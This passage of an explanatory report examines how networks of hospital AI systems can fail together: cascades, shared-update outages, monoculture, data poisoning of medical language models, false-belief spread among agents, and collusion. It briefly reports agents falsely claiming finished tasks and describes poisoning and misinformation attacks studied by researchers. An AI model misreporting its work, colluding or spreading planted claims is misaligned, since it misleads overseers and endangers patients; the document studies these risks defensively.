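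Anthropic gave hidden profiles to groups of four agents, all running on the same model. Each group discussed a choice between two options, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 discussions for each model and counted how often a majority chose the better option. Groups of Mythos 5, its best model in this test, did so about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the groups failed because of poor communication, not because the decisions were difficult.

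If four agents each voted by coin toss, the better option would get at least three votes 31% of the time, so the models at the bottom of the range did worse than chance, presumably because the shared facts misled them. Real cases are usually easier, since the facts everyone has tend to point to the right answer. These results show how well groups cope with a misleading first impression, not how often a hospital's panel would be wrong.

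They suggest that discussion among several systems is a poor substitute for one system with the whole record. If the hospitals are allowed to put the man's pharmacy, laboratory and hospital records in one place, they should probably do that first. If they aren't, each system could begin by listing the facts the others are likely to lack.

Telling agents to take lone dissenters more seriously would be risky, because it could make them trust unreliable sources more. In another of Anthropic's experiments, some models already relied too much on a source that regularly lied to them. The company concludes that its models all understand in the abstract that consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but don't act on this without prompting. Explicit instructions might help, and hospitals could test them cheaply.

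### When and with whom to share

Collecting opinions privately before anyone shares them, as a panel should, is also the simplest remedy for cascades. Bikhchandani and colleagues recommend something similar for second opinions, saying it may be best not to tell the second doctor what the first one thought. Banerjee shows that people who don't yet know the order in which they will choose may all agree to stop the first few from seeing others' choices.

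For people this has a cost, because those first few have to act on their own evidence alone. AI systems can mostly avoid it. Each can record a private verdict, wait for the others and only then recommend anything to a doctor. In the drug example, the difference would be large:

| How systems that are each right 70% of the time decide | Chance that the group is wrong |
|---|---|
| In turn, each seeing all earlier verdicts | 15.5% |
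| In turn within three separate groups, then by majority of the groups | 6.5% |
| 21 systems in private, then by majority | 2.6% |

The middle row follows a suggestion by Bikhchandani and colleagues that groups should sometimes stay separate and combine their conclusions later. For example, three countries could each run their own network and compare verdicts once a month. This keeps some of the benefit of sparse links without making anyone wait for news to travel around a ring. But the calculation assumes the groups' errors are independent, so the true figure will be higher if all three countries use the same model.

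A network could also exchange verdicts at fixed intervals. Verdicts reached within the same interval would then be independent, at least as far as communication is concerned. The right interval depends on how fast harm grows. In an outbreak that doubles every three days, each extra day of waiting means about 26% more cases, so even a daily exchange may be too slow. For a drug reaction that takes 300 days to show up in the data, a monthly exchange would do little harm. In both cases the network could still share raw findings immediately, because unexplained verdicts cause the lock-in.

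Damon Centola of the University of Pennsylvania has tested a similar arrangement with doctors. According to Forbes' *How Collective Intelligence Could Soon Reshape Medical Decision-Making*, clinicians in his networks first judge a case independently, then see their peers' anonymous answers and revise their own over several rounds. The networks are egalitarian, with nobody at the centre. His group found that this process improved collective accuracy and reduced diagnostic errors and disparities in care.

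The design deals with several of the problems above because the first answers are private and anonymous. Without names, nobody can defer to the most senior doctor the way the systems in the cascade example defer to the most accurate one. But the design works only if those who are wrong are more willing to change their minds than those who are right. That seems plausible for doctors, who often know when they are guessing. For AI systems, it would depend on how well their confidence matches their accuracy, which can't be learned from the experiments with clinicians.

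Private opinions help less if the systems think alike, as copies of one model often do. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents running the same model started work at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branches the same name.

None of these rules solves Zollman's problem, in which the evidence stops because everyone has made the same choice. To solve it, hospitals would have to agree beforehand how many cases justify giving up a treatment everywhere. Until they reach that number, a few hospitals could keep using the drug, with closer monitoring and their patients' consent, while the rest switch to an alternative. Those few hospitals could then find out whether the woman's and the man's reactions were a coincidence.

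## How one error can reach every hospital at once

Private verdicts stop hospitals' AI systems from copying one another's mistakes, but they don't help if every system receives the same mistake from its supplier. Harari's case for AI doctors in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* depends on a common supply route of this kind. It goes roughly like this:

1. When researchers discover a new disease or develop a new medicine, nobody can bring every human doctor up to date quickly.
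2. AI doctors on one network can all receive an update at once.
3. The update makes each of them better at treating patients.
4. So all patients benefit at once.

Step 3 is the weak step because a network delivers a faulty update as fast as a good one. If the update contains the wrong dose for the new medicine, every patient who needs that medicine is in danger on the same day. Harari raised this objection himself and answered that the network could run many rival algorithms. With many algorithms, though, step 2 is only partly true, because each supplier has to learn about the disease, change its own product and test it, so some patients would wait longer for the benefit.

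### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, many systems fail at once because they share a model, an update or a supplier. The systems don't need to communicate for this to happen. If two hospitals that have never exchanged a message install the same faulty update, their systems will both recommend the wrong dose. An information cascade can look the same from outside, since in both cases a thousand systems may give the same wrong answer, but a cascade happens only if systems receive one another's answers.

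Suppose that each of 1,000 hospitals loses its AI system on one day in 1,000, or about once every three years. If the faults are independent, an average of one hospital is without its system each day. Often there will be none, sometimes two or three, and ten or more only about once in 10 million days. If all the faults have one shared cause, the average is still one hospital per day, but all 1,000 hospitals lose their systems on the same day and none do on the other 999.

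The harm is very different, though. If one hospital loses its systems and has to send 50 emergency patients elsewhere, its neighbours can probably take them. If all 1,000 hospitals lose theirs at once, 50,000 patients need another hospital and none is available.

A hospital can't tell from its own history which kind of risk it faces, because it has one bad day every three years in either case. Somebody has to compare the dates across hospitals, and they can't do that until the first shared failure has happened.

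Shared causes also make backups less useful. If a hospital's main system and its backup each fail independently on one day in 1,000, both will be down on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. If a tenth of each system's failures have a cause that affects both, both will be down about once in 27 years. A third system would hardly help if the same cause affected it too.

### The CrowdStrike outage

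A single error has already affected many hospitals at once, though not because of AI. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update to Falcon, its software for protecting computers against attacks. The update contained an undetected error that disrupted millions of Microsoft computers around the world, according to a notice from the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024).

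Researchers later estimated that the outage interrupted digital services at at least 759 American hospitals. They found 1,098 disrupted services and classed 239 as patient-facing, 169 as relevant to hospital operations and 58 as relevant to research, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. These counts of services don't show how many patients were harmed.

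These hospitals failed together because they shared a security product, not because the fault spread from one to another. This could have happened even if their medical software had been different. Few people would think of a security product as part of patient care. A network of diagnosing systems would also rely on many shared services that are easy to overlook, including its cloud provider, its login service and its drug database.

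The faulty file was also small, a configuration update that changed what the existing program looked for. Customers could delay new versions of Falcon, but CrowdStrike sent configuration updates of this kind to everyone. Similarly, an AI supplier can change a model's diagnoses without changing its weights, by editing its standing instructions or the reference works it consults. A hospital that tests a system only when the weights change would miss this.

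CrowdStrike withdrew the file within 90 minutes, but many computers had already crashed and staff had to repair them by hand. The crashes were obvious, but an AI system that started to miss one disease in twenty would keep running, and the hospitals might not notice for months.

### Sharing a model that works

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it.

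*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that relying on a shared algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm has no fault. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own judgment. Under certain conditions, both firms choose the algorithm, and together they hire weaker candidates than they would if it didn't exist.

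The same can happen to two research centres that each choose one of three drugs to test against a new disease. The best drug would save 1,000 lives, the next 200 and the last none. Each centre's experts get the order right half the time and otherwise produce a random one. A shared AI gets it right 60% of the time and is otherwise random too. The centres choose in random order, and the second to choose has to take a drug that is still available. The average number of lives saved is then:

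| How the centres choose | First centre | Second centre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ask their own experts | 529 | 529 | 1,058 |
| Only the first centre uses the AI | 570 | 508 | 1,078 |
| Both use the AI | 520 | 520 | 1,040 |

Each centre will save more lives itself by using the AI, whatever the other does. But if both use it, they will save 18 fewer lives in total than if both relied on their own experts, because they will be working from the same list. If the AI ranks the best drug last, neither centre will test it, whereas two separate groups of experts are less likely to both overlook it.

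The loss in this example is under 2%, and a later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. The theorem also applies only to decision-makers who compete for the same thing. Hospitals mostly don't compete when they diagnose patients, since diagnosing the man with the rash doesn't stop another patient from getting the same diagnosis.

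One objection to monoculture is stronger in medicine than in hiring. Critics worry that a person whom a shared algorithm rejects once will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. That reply doesn't work for diagnoses, because their number isn't fixed. If a woman with an unusual disease visits three hospitals whose systems each miss it 20% of the time, independently, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. If the three hospitals use the same model and it misses her disease, she will probably get the same wrong answer three times.

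Variety can also lead to more healthy people receiving a false diagnosis. If each system wrongly finds a disease in 5% of healthy people, a healthy person checked by three independent systems has a 14% chance of at least one false diagnosis.

Hedden and Raghavan think the best objection to monoculture may be that it discourages exploration. In their simulations, 1,000 people who all saw the same results identified the better of two options less often than 1,000 people split into separate groups. This resembles Zollman's finding about well-connected researchers. But the effect comes from sharing results, so hospitals that used different models but pooled all their data could also suffer from it.

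Copies of one model also tend to act alike when each has a free choice, as with the 18 of 30 agents that gave their code branches the same name. Anthropic saw this in other experiments. In one, it asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, and more than half built one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different information and won't all run on its models.

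Sensible advice can lead to a bad outcome when many systems give it at once. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs. Similarly, if a thousand hospital systems recommended the same replacement for the blood pressure drug on one morning, pharmacies could run out of the replacement even if it was right for every patient.

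Telling the systems to differ may not be enough. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which people diverged when the rules of a game rewarded it, but language models kept making similar choices.

### Models that learn from one another's records

Suppliers retrain models on recent records, and more and more of those records describe patients whose care an AI system has already affected. If a model's warning leads to treatment that prevents harm, the record shows a patient who had warning signs but did well. A model retrained on such records can then underestimate how dangerous those signs are without treatment.

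Say that 40% of patients with a certain pattern of blood results become dangerously ill unless they get early treatment. A model learns this and warns doctors about any patient whose risk is above 20%. The doctors treat these patients early, and only 10% of them become ill. If the supplier then retrains the model on the new records, it will learn that the pattern carries a risk of 10% and will stop giving warnings. Doctors will stop treating these patients early, and the rate will go back up to 40%. In a network that pools its records, even hospitals that never used the original model would get the mistaken retrained one.

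Vaid and colleagues simulated this kind of feedback in 2023, using records of intensive care patients in New York and Boston. Retraining a model on records that its own warnings had changed made it worse at recognising patients who were not at risk. A model for one condition could also spoil the data for a model of another condition. The simulation shows that the problem is possible, but not how common it is in hospitals.

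Models can also learn one another's mistakes directly, if one system's diagnoses become the next one's training data. Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on AI-generated data gradually lose the variety of the original data, according to *Culture in the Code* (2026). Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems list a similar decline among the recurring risks of interacting agents, according to Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*. The researchers' detailed scenarios are about electricity grids and social welfare, not medicine.

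Patients with rare diseases would probably suffer most. Each new model might recognise only 80% of the cases that its training data labels correctly. If its diagnoses then become the labels for the next model, only about a third of the cases will still have the right label after five rounds. This is a worst case, because it assumes that no biopsy, specialist or later illness ever leads anyone to correct a wrong label.

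Hospitals can avoid much of this by recording which diagnoses came from software, which warnings led to treatment, and what independent tests found. Suppliers could then give more weight to confirmed diagnoses. They could also compare treated patients with similar patients who got no warning, but there may be few such patients once every hospital uses the model.

### Limiting the damage from an update

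In a staged release, the supplier sends an update to a few hospitals, waits for problems and then sends it to more. Suppose that the 1,000 hospitals see 100 patients a day each, that a faulty update would harm one patient in 1,000, and that people need three days to notice. If the supplier updates every hospital at once, 300 patients come to harm. If it starts with ten hospitals, the expected number is three. (There is a 5% chance that nobody at those ten hospitals comes to harm in three days, in which case the supplier would miss the fault.)

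If a good update would save one patient in 10,000, trying it at only ten hospitals for three days leads to about 30 deaths at the other hospitals that the update would have prevented. On these numbers, staging the release is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above 1 in 11. Most updates are presumably routine, and for one that would save a tenth as many patients, a chance of about 1 in 100 is enough.

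Delay matters more with Harari's new disease, especially if cases are doubling every few days. But the network can immediately send every doctor a message about the disease, which they can read and question, and still change the software's own recommendations in stages. That would keep much of the benefit of simultaneous updating with less of the danger.

The first hospitals to receive a new version should vary in equipment and patients, or a fault that affects only old scanners or young children may go unnoticed. Suppliers can also use shadow deployment, in which the new version analyses real patients' data but its output doesn't affect their care, so all 1,000 hospitals could test it at the same time. Shadow deployment wouldn't show how doctors respond to the output, so a staged release would still be useful afterwards.

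If a fault gets through, hospitals can roll back to the previous version. This requires a working copy of the old version and a way to install it that doesn't depend on the broken system. Many computers lacked such a way in the CrowdStrike outage. Rolling back doesn't reverse treatments or remove wrong diagnoses from patients' records. Somebody needs a list of the patients the faulty version assessed, and should check them again before any model trains on their records.

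Keeping an old version of a model protects a hospital only against faults that the update introduced. If both versions misread the same kind of scan, the hospital needs a model from another supplier. If two suppliers each served half the hospitals and failed independently on one day in 1,000, outages would happen about twice as often as with a single supplier, but nearly all would affect only half the hospitals. Both suppliers would fail together on one day in a million. Each city would need some hospitals with each supplier, so that patients affected by an outage could go to another hospital nearby, because they can't easily go to one 300 kilometres away.

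AI systems from two suppliers may not be independent, because both suppliers may rent the same underlying model or run on the same cloud. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that even separately developed models often make the same mistakes. To find out whether two products are independent, a hospital would have to ask the suppliers what their products depend on and test whether they miss diagnoses in the same patients.

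### When variety means using a weaker model

A hospital that chooses the second-best model to avoid using the same one as every other hospital gives its own patients worse care now, in return for protection against a shared error that may never happen. This is a serious objection, because the harm from worse care can be much larger than the expected benefit of that protection.

Suppose the best model misses 10% of diagnoses and the second-best misses 12%. If half of the 100,000 daily patients get the weaker model, it will miss 1,000 more diagnoses a day than the best model would, or a million more in 1,000 days. Now suppose the best model is unavailable everywhere on one of those 1,000 days, and doctors working without it miss 20%. That adds 10,000 missed diagnoses. Even if the outage did other harm, that harm would have to be enormous to justify giving half the patients the weaker model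 every day.

A hidden fault is a better reason to keep a variety of models, because it can last much longer than a day. If it raised the best model's miss rate from 10% to 20% and nobody noticed for 100 days, the extra misses would also reach a million. But hospitals can guard against this without giving anyone the weaker model's advice, by running it silently on a sample of patients and investigating when the two models begin to disagree more often. They can also keep it ready for days when the main model is down.

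Hospitals may sometimes be able to use different models without any of them having to accept a weaker one. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research by Black and colleagues that found many equally accurate models for the same task that gave conflicting predictions for individual people. Hospitals could each use a different one of these models without lowering the average quality of care.

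Combining the models could be better still. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates did slightly better than separate algorithms, and both did better than an ordinary shared algorithm. The simulations assumed that the firms' errors were independent, so hospitals should expect a smaller gain. A combined system is also still a single product that one bad update could disable, so it would need staged releases and a backup.

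### Who approves the changes

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software that qualifies as a medical device. Requiring a new application for every improvement would lead manufacturers to update their models rarely, and patients would not benefit from what the models could have learned. But if manufacturers could make any change without further review, a model would soon differ so much from the version the FDA reviewed that the original review would be of little use.

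The FDA's compromise is the predetermined change control plan, which it first proposed in 2019, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024). It issued final guidance in December 2024 and the current version in August 2025. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three things:

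- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them;
- an assessment of their effects.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each. For example, a company might plan to retrain its chest X-ray model every three months, test each version on the same set of patients, and release it only if it misses no more cases than before. The plan could also include a staged release and a rollback procedure.

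*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) points out that some changes still need a new application. Teaching the X-ray model to recognise a disease that was unknown when the company wrote its plan would probably be one of them. If so, the plans would speed up the update in Harari's own example less than most others.

The plans also suit manufacturers that control their own models. Many products that use generative AI, which writes text or creates images, run on another company's model, and that company may update it after the medical product is on sale, according to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*. The manufacturer may know little about how the other company trained the model. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to tell where an error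 comes from.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on such products. It suggests that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper doesn't set any rules, and the comment period ended on 19 October.

In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. But large hospital groups already give their staff general chatbots. Unless the FDA treats these chatbots as medical devices, their suppliers can presumably change the models without showing the agency a plan. Whether anyone tests the new version first will then depend on the hospitals' contracts.

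## False reports and deliberate corruption

Testing a model before release doesn't protect hospitals from false information the model receives afterwards. A laboratory machine may give wrong readings, somebody may mistype a number, or a member of the network may deliberately mislead the others.

AI agents can also send false reports that nobody intended. In *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break a group of agents that had their own computers and email accounts. Several times, agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. The researchers had set aside the software's security recommendations and were looking for possible failures, so the study doesn't show how common such failures are. In a hospital network, an agent could similarly report "no other patients with this reaction" after its search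 has crashed.

### Byzantine faults

In a Byzantine fault, a member of a network sends false or inconsistent reports, by accident or on purpose. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around a city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some may be traitors.

Suppose hospital A has to tell hospitals B and C whether to stop using a shared model. B and C must do the same thing, and if A is honest, they must do what it says. B receives "stop" from A, but C tells B that A said "continue". B can't tell whether A sent two different messages or C is misreporting the one it got. Because A may be honest, B has to obey it and stop. But if A did send different messages, C is in the same position and obeys the "continue" it received, so two honest hospitals do opposite things.

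A fourth hospital, D, solves the problem:

1. A sends its instruction to B, C and D.
2. Each of them tells the other two what it received.
3. Each follows the majority of its three values.

If A is faulty, the other three end up with the same three values and make the same decision. If D is faulty, B and C each have two correct values out of three.

Lamport and colleagues proved that, with unsigned messages, a network needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to reach agreement despite *f* faulty ones. A network of 1,000 hospitals could therefore reach agreement despite 333 faulty ones. Their method takes *f* + 1 rounds, and the number of messages rises steeply. Four hospitals with one faulty member need nine messages, while 31 hospitals with ten faulty members need more than 2 quadrillion. Later methods need far fewer messages.

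Digital signatures make agreement much easier. If A has to sign its messages, B and C can show each other the signed "stop" and "continue". Both then know that A is faulty and can fall back on a rule they agreed on beforehand. If nobody can forge signatures, the method works no matter how many members are faulty.

But a signature only proves who sent a report and that nobody has altered it since. If A signs "none of our patients lost platelets" and sends it to everyone, all the hospitals will agree on A's statement even if it is false. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty device may supply a meaningless value, and that their method can only make sure everybody uses the same one. They recommend several separate sources for any important input, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system. Only one hospital measured the platelets of the woman who reacted to her blood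 pressure drug, so there is no second source for her case.

Most sharing between hospitals doesn't need this kind of agreement. Two hospitals can hold different opinions about a drug for a while without much harm. Hospitals need agreement mainly when they have to act together, for example when their models must have identical weights after a round of training.

### When one report is far from the rest

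Suppose five hospitals report how many patients with unexplained fevers they saw today: 10, 11, 12, 11 and 100. The mean is 28.8, which is far from every report. The median, the middle value when the reports are in order, is 11. If the fifth hospital saw 10 patients and typed an extra zero, the median is much closer than the mean to the typical count. The fifth hospital can make the mean as high as it likes by reporting a larger number, but the median will be 11 whatever it reports.

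Robust aggregation applies this idea to federated learning. Federated averaging uses a mean, so one hospital with wildly wrong weight changes can spoil the shared model. The server can instead:

- take the median of the proposed changes for each weight;
- drop the highest and lowest proposals and average the rest, which is called a trimmed mean;
- limit how large a change any one hospital can make;
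- ignore hospitals whose changes are very different from everyone else's.

These methods assume that most hospitals are honest and broadly similar. They also conflict with secure aggregation, which hides each hospital's numbers from the server, so the server can't compute their median without extra cryptography.

The main difficulty is that the fifth hospital may be right. If it really has 100 patients with unexplained fevers, its report is the only important one of the five, and the median discards it. The same happens in training. Suppose four hospitals propose no change to a weight and the fifth proposes +0.4 because it alone treats patients with a new disease. The mean is +0.08, which at least moves the model in the right direction, but the median is zero, however many rounds are run. The median could exclude a children's hospital, or one that serves an unusual population, in every round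 even if that hospital had made no mistake.

Tuning the filter doesn't remove this problem, because a filter loose enough to accept every honest hospital will also accept some harmful changes, and a stricter one will reject some honest hospitals. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* notes that natural differences between sites make malicious behaviour harder to detect.

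For reports that people can read, though, the network can exclude an outlier from the average and still investigate it. If, on any given day, one hospital in 1,000 sends an extremely high count by mistake and one in 100,000 sends one because of a real outbreak, then 99% of outliers are mistakes. Phoning about every outlier still seems well worth the trouble, because in a network of 300 hospitals it would take only about 110 calls a year, and one of them would probably uncover an outbreak.

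A hospital can't say whether its weight changes are medically sensible, but it could test the shared model on its own patients and report poor results. If the model does badly, a clustered or personalised model might suit the hospital better.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means corrupting the data that a model learns from so that the model becomes unreliable. Even a very small amount of corrupted data can do this. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a training dataset with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to spread medical errors. The effect can be modest. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, false claims about vaccines at this level increased harmful content by 4.8%.

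The corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for existing models fine-tuned on poisoned data. So a hospital that relies on a model's benchmark scores would probably not notice the corruption.

More data may not help either. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, reviewed 41 studies and concluded that 100 to 500 corrupted examples can be enough to compromise a medical model, however large the rest of the dataset is. If so, pooling records from 300 hospitals doesn't protect the shared model from one hospital's bad records, and it gives staff at all 300 a chance to corrupt it. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that discovery would commonly take 6 to 12 months,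 though their attack scenarios are hypothetical.

Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and symptoms. Their check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. But it has a similar weakness to the median, because a newly discovered drug reaction wouldn't be in the database. If the model's answer included the claim that the blood pressure drug destroys platelets, the check might well flag this as misinformation.

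Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing a model's answers with those of its earlier versions and of other suppliers' models, and having clinicians review the disagreements. This resembles running a second model silently to catch a bad update. The method doesn't depend on a list of known facts. However, nobody has validated it for this purpose, and it would miss corruption that affected all the models.

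### How false claims spread

A false claim that gets past these checks spreads if each system that accepts it passes it, on average, to more than one other system that also accepts it. The same threshold determines whether an infection becomes an epidemic.

Suppose each system that accepts the claim passes it to five others, and a third of them accept it. Each acceptance leads to 1.67 more, so if the network is large enough, one false report leads to about 165 new acceptances at the tenth step. If each system passes the claim to only two others, each acceptance leads to 0.67 more, and the claim dies out after about three systems on average have accepted it, including the first.

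Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) tested these numbers with six instances of Grok 4.3, a model from xAI, in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. They gave one instance a false answer to a made-up question. On average, 0.67 of its neighbours adopted the answer when it had two neighbours, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five.

But the one-third acceptance rate came from the design of the experiment. Each false report carried a stated reliability of 80%, and only two of the six instances had a less reliable source of their own. The model preferred the more reliable source in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore shows that more links expose more systems to a false claim, but it doesn't measure how readily systems accept one. It also shows that a claim can be above the threshold and still stop early. With four or five neighbours, the claim reached a third of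 the other instances, and none of the rest would accept it.

Fewer links would slow the spread of false claims but leave each system with fewer opinions to compare. In one calculation, 32 systems are each right 65% of the time, independently, and each needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. If a system that holds a false claim has an average 4% chance of convincing each neighbour, the claim dies out when each system has fewer than 25 neighbours. At 8%, it spreads even with 16, so no network can both reach 90% accuracy and stop the claim from spreading.

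The calculation assumes that adding a link doesn't weaken the existing ones. If each sender had a fixed amount of communication to divide among its recipients, adding recipients would not affect the threshold. Doctors who phone their colleagues have roughly this limit, but a program can send the same message to 1,000 hospitals as easily as to five.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how easily models accept false claims. The researchers put one agent that promoted a false claim among five honest ones. The agents exchanged messages for ten rounds, kept private notes, and could search a small simulated web, where they also added articles. The researchers used 540 invented claims and ten models.

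Each model accepted at most 9% of the claims when the researchers asked about them directly. After the ten rounds, the honest agents accepted between 34% and 96%, depending on the model and on which agents could communicate with each other. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the fewest, averaging 35%, while GPT-5.5 accepted 50% and Qwen3-32B about 95%. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Removing the dishonest agent halfway through made almost no difference, because its articles and the other agents' notes remained.

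None of the claims was medical, and all concerned things that don't exist, so the simulated web contained only what the agents wrote about them. Hospital systems could compare a claim about a common drug with their own patients' records, and would presumably do better. But most hospitals have no cases of a reaction that affects 1 patient in 100,000, so they would depend on other members' reports nearly as much as the agents in the experiment did.

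### Finding the unreliable source

A system that receives several reports can sometimes work out which source is unreliable. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted informants. Each informant described part of the situation, and one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable.

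As Anthropic raised the rate of lying, the accuracy of its Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better. The agent could have caught the liar because the informants' reports overlapped. Anthropic compared the models with a simple rule that ignores an informant as soon as two others contradict it.

This rule would be harder to use in medicine. Hospitals rarely describe the same patient, so an invented case may never contradict another report. And if two hospitals' machines have the same fault, the rule would exclude a third hospital whose readings are correct.

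### What the defences cost in time

Yu and colleagues also tried four defences. The first two in this table applied from the start, and the last two began after the claim had spread and the dishonest agent had left.

| Defence | Honest agents that accepted the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Reminding agents to think independently | 79.7% |
| Labelling the original web pages as official | 83.4% |
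| Adding articles that refute the claim | 57.1% |
| Sending every agent a correction | 27.8% |

The labels told agents which sources to trust, and they probably failed because the official pages never mentioned the claim. Corrections worked best, but more than a quarter of the agents still believed the claim after seeing them.

A network can correct a report only if it can trace where the report went. Provenance is the record of where a report came from and what it was based on. It includes the hospital, the patients (under code numbers), the test or software that produced the finding, and any earlier reports it relied on. Software can attach this record in well under a second. A doctor can then see that five alarming reports all describe one woman, and the network can trace everything that followed from a mistake. Cautious wording is no substitute for this record, because "One hospital suspects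 the drug" still passes the suspicion on. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) found that false claims persisted when models received earlier AI-generated text, although the models endorsed them less openly. However, a dishonest hospital can falsify a provenance record as easily as it can invent a patient.

Judging a report by the hospital's reputation adds no delay, but a reputation takes a long time to build. Suppose later tests confirm 80% of the alerts from reliable hospitals and 50% of those from unreliable ones. The network needs about 25 alerts from a hospital to tell which kind it is, with a 5% chance of misclassifying either kind. At one alert a month, that takes about two years. A good record may also be a poor guide to the next report, because somebody may have broken into the hospital's system or the hospital may never have seen the disease before. The first hospital to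 report a new disease will have an unconfirmed alert on its record until somebody else finds a case.

Independent confirmation is the strongest protection, but it can be very slow. If 1,000 patients across the network start the drug each day and 1 in 100,000 reacts, a second case will take another 100 days on average to appear. Another hospital could check the first case within days by repeating the woman's blood test in its own laboratory and having a doctor read her notes. This would rule out an invented patient or a faulty machine, but not a coincidence. In a fast-growing outbreak, a second hospital may well have cases of its own within days.

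Quarantine means keeping a suspicious report out of averages, training data and automatic decisions until somebody has checked it. The delay depends on how many people are available to check. A network that receives 10,000 reports a day and quarantines 2% of them needs about 33 hours of staff time a day if each review takes ten minutes. With too few reviewers, a genuine warning could wait behind dozens of reports that were held back because of typing errors.

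The network could mark the woman's case "one patient, one hospital, not yet confirmed" and show it to the man's doctor immediately, without waiting for that review. Cancelling the drug at every hospital should wait for the second blood test.

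## Conflict and collusion among many AI systems

Agents that act on a network's reports can do harm together even if every report is true. If two hospitals' agents learn that a blood pressure drug is dangerous, both may rush to order the last stocks of the replacement, and the companies that sell the replacement may have agents too.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. The medical examples in this table are hypothetical.

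| Failure | What happens | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | A hospital's agents flood the queue for its scanner with duplicate requests |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate, though all of them could gain | A hospital's agent and an insurer's agent hold up a scan with paperwork |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people don't want them to | Drug suppliers' agents keep prices high |

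Miscoordination should become rarer as models get better at communicating and predicting one another. Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because both come from the agents' goals, which more capable agents pursue more effectively.

### Competing for a scanner

Suppose a hospital has twenty agents booking its one MRI scanner, all instructed to get the hospital's sickest patients scanned first. None of them can see what the others have requested, so each keeps sending requests until it gets an answer. The duplicate requests tie up the booking software and delay the sickest patient's scan. This is miscoordination, because all twenty agents have the same goal.

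If the agents can communicate, one can announce a plan and the rest can follow it. Hammond and colleagues point out that this works when the agents' goals are identical, because the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. But the agents also have to interpret the plan the same way. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, to pull over to the right for ambulances, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian rules. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Hospital agents could fail in the same way if "priority 1" meant the most urgent patients in one department and the least urgent in another.

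Now suppose each agent has to get its own department's patients scanned as early as possible. The same flood of requests is then a conflict between the agents. Say the booking software can answer ten requests a second, chosen at random, and each agent sends one every ten seconds, so every request gets an answer. If one agent starts sending 30 a second, it accounts for 94% of the requests, and the software answers fewer than a third of the other agents' requests. They can win back their share by sending 30 a second too, but then the software answers only one request in 60, and each agent has the same 5% share as at the start.

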